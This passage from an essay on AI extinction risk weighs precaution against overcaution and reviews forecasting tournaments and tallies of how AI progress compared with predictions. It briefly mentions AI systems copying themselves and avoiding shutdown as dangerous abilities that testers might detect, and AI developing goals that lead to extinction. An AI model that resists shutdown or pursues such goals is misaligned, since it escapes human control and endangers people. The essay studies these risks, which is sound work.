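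Bensinger answered that he was not asking for much conservatism. He would call it conservative to guard against risks of one in a thousand or less, as designers of bridges and cars routinely do. He wanted people to take their own risk estimates seriously when these were "1-in-10 rather than 1-in-1000".

The arithmetic supports him. If the probability of a disaster is 10%, a $10 precaution that halves the risk is worth taking whenever the loss would exceed $200. If the probability is one in a quadrillion, the loss would have to exceed $20 quadrillion. Only the second case depends on an astronomical loss, and the decision there depends entirely on a probability that nobody can estimate.

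This reply, however, depends on the 10% estimate being sound. Another participant in these debates suspected that people say 5% when they mean that they can't rule something out. With so much unknown, one would expect estimates to range from one in 20 to one in a million, yet hardly anyone offers 0.1%. Some middling estimates come from people who know the technology well. *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the researcher gave this estimate after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. Expertise in building AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects, but the researcher at least knows the subject, unlike the mugger in Pascal's mugging.

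Ordinary safety rules can also apply when the probability is below 10%. MIT Sloan reported on a study of 272 experts that used the Delphi method, in which participants revise their answers over several rounds. The study found that catastrophic risks from AI were far above standard thresholds for tolerable risk. Regulators in other industries usually set these thresholds at tiny fractions of one per cent, so a risk can exceed them without any appeal to the whole future of humanity.

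### The dangers of too much caution

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought AI risk to a wide audience, has worried that people might become too afraid of AI. In an interview with the website UnHerd, quoted in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, he said it would be "tragic" if humanity never developed advanced AI, and compared public alarm to a wrecking ball that nobody can steer precisely. He said a strong enough stigma might lead to a "permafrost" in which nobody ever builds advanced AI, and humanity might then die out in some other way, perhaps through synthetic biology. He thought this unlikely, and still wanted slightly more concern about AI than there was at the time.

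Bensinger agreed that never building advanced AI would be a catastrophe, and said that MIRI's leaders thought so too. But he thought people were far more likely to underreact than overreact, and that underreacting would do far more harm. He expected some overreaction in any realistic future where humanity survives, since people rarely react by exactly the right amount.

They disagree partly about numbers. Suppose that a precaution halves the risk of extinction from AI but creates a 5% chance of a permanent ban, and that the ban would be as bad as extinction.

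| Extinction risk without the precaution | Extinction risk with it | Chance of avoiding both disasters without it | Chance of avoiding both disasters with it | Highest chance of a ban worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 80% | 85.5% | 11% |
| 4% | 2% | 96% | 93.1% | 2% |

The precaution helps if the probability of disaster is 20% and does harm if it is 4%. If a permanent ban is much less bad than extinction, as *Bostrom Goes Unheard* maintains, a higher chance of such a ban is acceptable. Bostrom's worry therefore adds another harm to weigh, but whether the precaution is worthwhile still depends on the probability of disaster.

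A permanent ban would also be hard to achieve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says that halting the race would take global coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. Martin thought the industry's competing incentives could make even a slowdown unlikely. Any body strong enough to enforce a halt everywhere would itself be dangerously powerful.

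Caution also has less dramatic drawbacks. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* say that speculation about extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Delay also slows economic growth, and *The Economics of p(doom)* asks how much extinction risk a benevolent planner should accept in return for faster growth.

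Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, applied the objection to policy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world gradually, over decades, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. Others expect superintelligence, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that policymakers can resolve the disagreement by assigning probabilities to each view. Compromise does not work well either, because the two views call for conflicting policies. Confining powerful AI to a few closely supervised companies might help contain a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, it concentrates power and leaves everyone dependent on a few systems that can fail. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning measures that limit damage and help society recover from many kinds of trouble, and better evidence about how people use AI.

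Resilience is itself a form of caution about outcomes, so they are objecting to particular precautions. Their advice suits disasters that people can survive and recover from, but not extinction. Deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction requires an estimate of its probability, which they hoped to do without.

### Who has to show that AI is safe

People who disagree about the probability of catastrophe could still agree in advance on who bears the burden of proof. AI companies might set limits on how capable their systems may become, and require any developer that wants to exceed a limit to show adequate safeguards first, so that critics would not have to prove danger. The agreed slowdown that Alexander supports, with tests of each generation before release, could work in much this way. Such a rule needs a good measure of capability. A score for how well a model predicts text, for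 example, could miss much of what the model gains from later training that rewards successful behaviour. A company could then make its models much more capable without reaching a limit, and so without having to show that they were safe.

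## How cautious forecasts of AI have fared

People who are cautious about claims usually expect next year's AI to be a little better than this year's, and leave it to others to show that it will be much better. Their predictions are easier to test than a forecast of extinction, because many predictions about AI's abilities have now reached their deadlines.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

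From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its participants were 80 superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and related subjects. The institute wanted to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether good short-range forecasters tend to share a particular view of the long run.

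Participants gave probabilities, explained them in writing, and revised them over several stages of team discussion. The institute offered money for explanations that persuaded others. It also wanted to reward accuracy, but forecasts for dates as distant as 2100 could not be scored in time to award prizes, so on those questions it paid participants for correctly predicting what the others would say. Those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of risk. This is weak evidence for the low estimates, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

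The median estimates differed widely. Catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and extinction includes the population falling below 5,000.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI, where the experts' estimate was about eight times the other group's. The Forecasting Research Institute (2023) reported in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspected that people were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier when no result will arrive in time to prove them wrong. The most worried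 participants gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Slow discussion was another reason so few people changed their minds. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning.

Neither median is a very reliable measurement. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out. The wording of the questions may also have affected the answers. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, with different examples, their median estimate fell from 5% to one in 15 million. The experts and superforecasters were probably less suggestible, but nobody tested them in the same way.

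The institute asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce existential risks. Both gave AI the largest share, despite the superforecasters' low estimates of its risk. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as one caused by AI, so they may have felt that AI was getting too little attention for the risk it posed. Like LeCun in 2015, they were cautious about claims of AI risk but still wanted precautions.

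### The first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute singled out four that concerned AI. Three were about scores on the standard tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI reached that standard in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

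| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. If each group were a single forecaster and the four results were independent, multiplying the likelihood ratios under Bayes's rule would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the same advances in language models lay behind all four results. If the results amount to a single surprise, the ratio is only about 2.5 to 1. The right ratio is probably between the two, closer to the lower figure.

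Outside AI, forecasts of little change were much more accurate. Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million. The superforecasters tended to expect slower change, which made them more accurate on these questions but less accurate on AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

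Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. The rule did well because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A second rule, which extended the current trend, did well for similar reasons. Predicting no change is the purest form of caution about claims, and it worked well as a general policy. But AI has improved rapidly in recent years, so the two rules give very different forecasts for it.

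### Todd's tally

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. In October 2026 he compared 18 months of AI progress with a wider set of forecasts, made by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders, the public and himself. Many of the forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a continuing survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Todd had joined as a forecaster. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months took between six and 18.

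Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) by the end of 2026. According to Todd, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. The forecast was low, but it still implied that revenue would roughly triple in a year, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had annualized revenue of about $30 billion at the end of 2025.

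Todd's own error on FrontierMath was much larger. FrontierMath is a collection of extremely hard math problems with answers that a computer can check. He predicted that the best score would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Todd traced some of his errors to how he often forecast progress, at a pace halfway between the recent one and the older average. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Choosing the midpoint is sensible when a burst of progress may be luck, but the faster pace continued. He had also misread low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% looks trivial, but when scores grow by doubling, it is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

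AI researchers could be just as wrong. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had foreseen such progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

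Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and it has had none. Those who doubted in 2025 that AI models with better test scores would quickly transform ordinary work have so far been right.

### Whether the selection matters

Todd scored many of his forecasts before their deadlines, which makes underestimates easier to find. A forecast that AI will score 32% by December is wrong as soon as AI scores 33%, but a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until December has passed. Todd admitted that his own median forecast of $225 billion for frontier AI revenue at the end of 2026 might prove too optimistic, but in October it could not yet count as a miss. The forecasts that AI had already overtaken were still wrong, but a tally taken in the middle of the period will exaggerate how one-sided the errors are.

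The choice of forecasters also matters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined predictions by 421 people. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, had recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they were far from typical. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close to the actual results.

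| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
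| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

This group was almost exactly right about FrontierMath, whereas Todd had predicted a lower score for a date a year later. The group overestimated progress on software repairs and predicted half the revenue the companies achieved. "Almost everyone" is therefore a little too strong. People who already expected rapid progress were about right on most tests, which is further evidence against assuming modest change. Yet within the group, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

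A different selection can make AI forecasts look exaggerated. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the best-known public predictions. By September it had settled five, and only the one about an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The misses included predictions that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five famous predictions are too few to establish a rate, and people tend to remember predictions for their boldness. Hit-or-miss grading also gives a forecast that comes true a year late the same score as one that never comes true. Both tallies can be right, since typical forecasters may underestimate progress even if the most prominent ones overestimate it.

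### Progress is not harm

These results concern what AI can do, how much people pay for it and how the public regards it, rather than whether it causes a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their estimates of long-run risk and found correlations close to zero, meaning that more accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried. Only some of the questions were about AI, so this is a limited test, but it gives no reason to adopt the experts' 3% estimate merely because they were less wrong about mathematics scores.

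In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked more closely at the disagreement by bringing together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how they spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking by video. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

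The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the worried group gave 88%. The two groups disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics doubted that such systems would often develop goals that lead to human extinction, thought that killing everyone would remain difficult, and expected society to respond better. A sceptic of this kind can accept every score in Todd's tally without much changing his estimate of the risk of extinction.

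The two groups also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers ought to change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation that tests AI models would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But they expected one of their strongest questions to close only about 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap. Questions about progress on many ordinary abilities and AI's near-term economic effects seemed even less informative.

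The sceptics' low estimate of AI risk by 2100 comes partly from expecting the dangerous period to arrive later. Their median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, not far below the worried group's 40%. If progress keeps outpacing forecasts, the part of their case that depends on timing gets weaker.

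In a survey after the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. When told to assume that AI able to replace all human labour would exist by 2070, they put the chance of human extinction at 1%. Experts went from 2% to 6%. The two questions defined extinction slightly differently, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a superforecaster who became certain of fast progress would be about four times as worried, and still less worried than the experts were without that assumption.

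Some forecasts are about dangerous capabilities, which fall between AI progress and actual harm. The forecasters Epoch AI studied gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse from medium to high during 2025, and OpenAI did raise it. They had underestimated how much AI could help people with only basic training. The rating is more relevant to catastrophe than a mathematics score, but it measures what someone could do with a model. An attack also requires someone willing to attempt it and defences that fail.

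Faster progress also doesn't show which precautions work. The precaution in the earlier example, which cost 10 and halved the risk of losing 1,000, broke even at a probability of 2%. Suppose someone raises their estimate of the probability from 1% to 2% after surprisingly fast progress. If that progress leaves less time to prepare, so that the precaution removes only a quarter of the risk, it saves 0.02 × 0.25 × 1,000 = 5, the same as it did at 1%. That is still less than it costs, though a precaution that works faster might be worthwhile.
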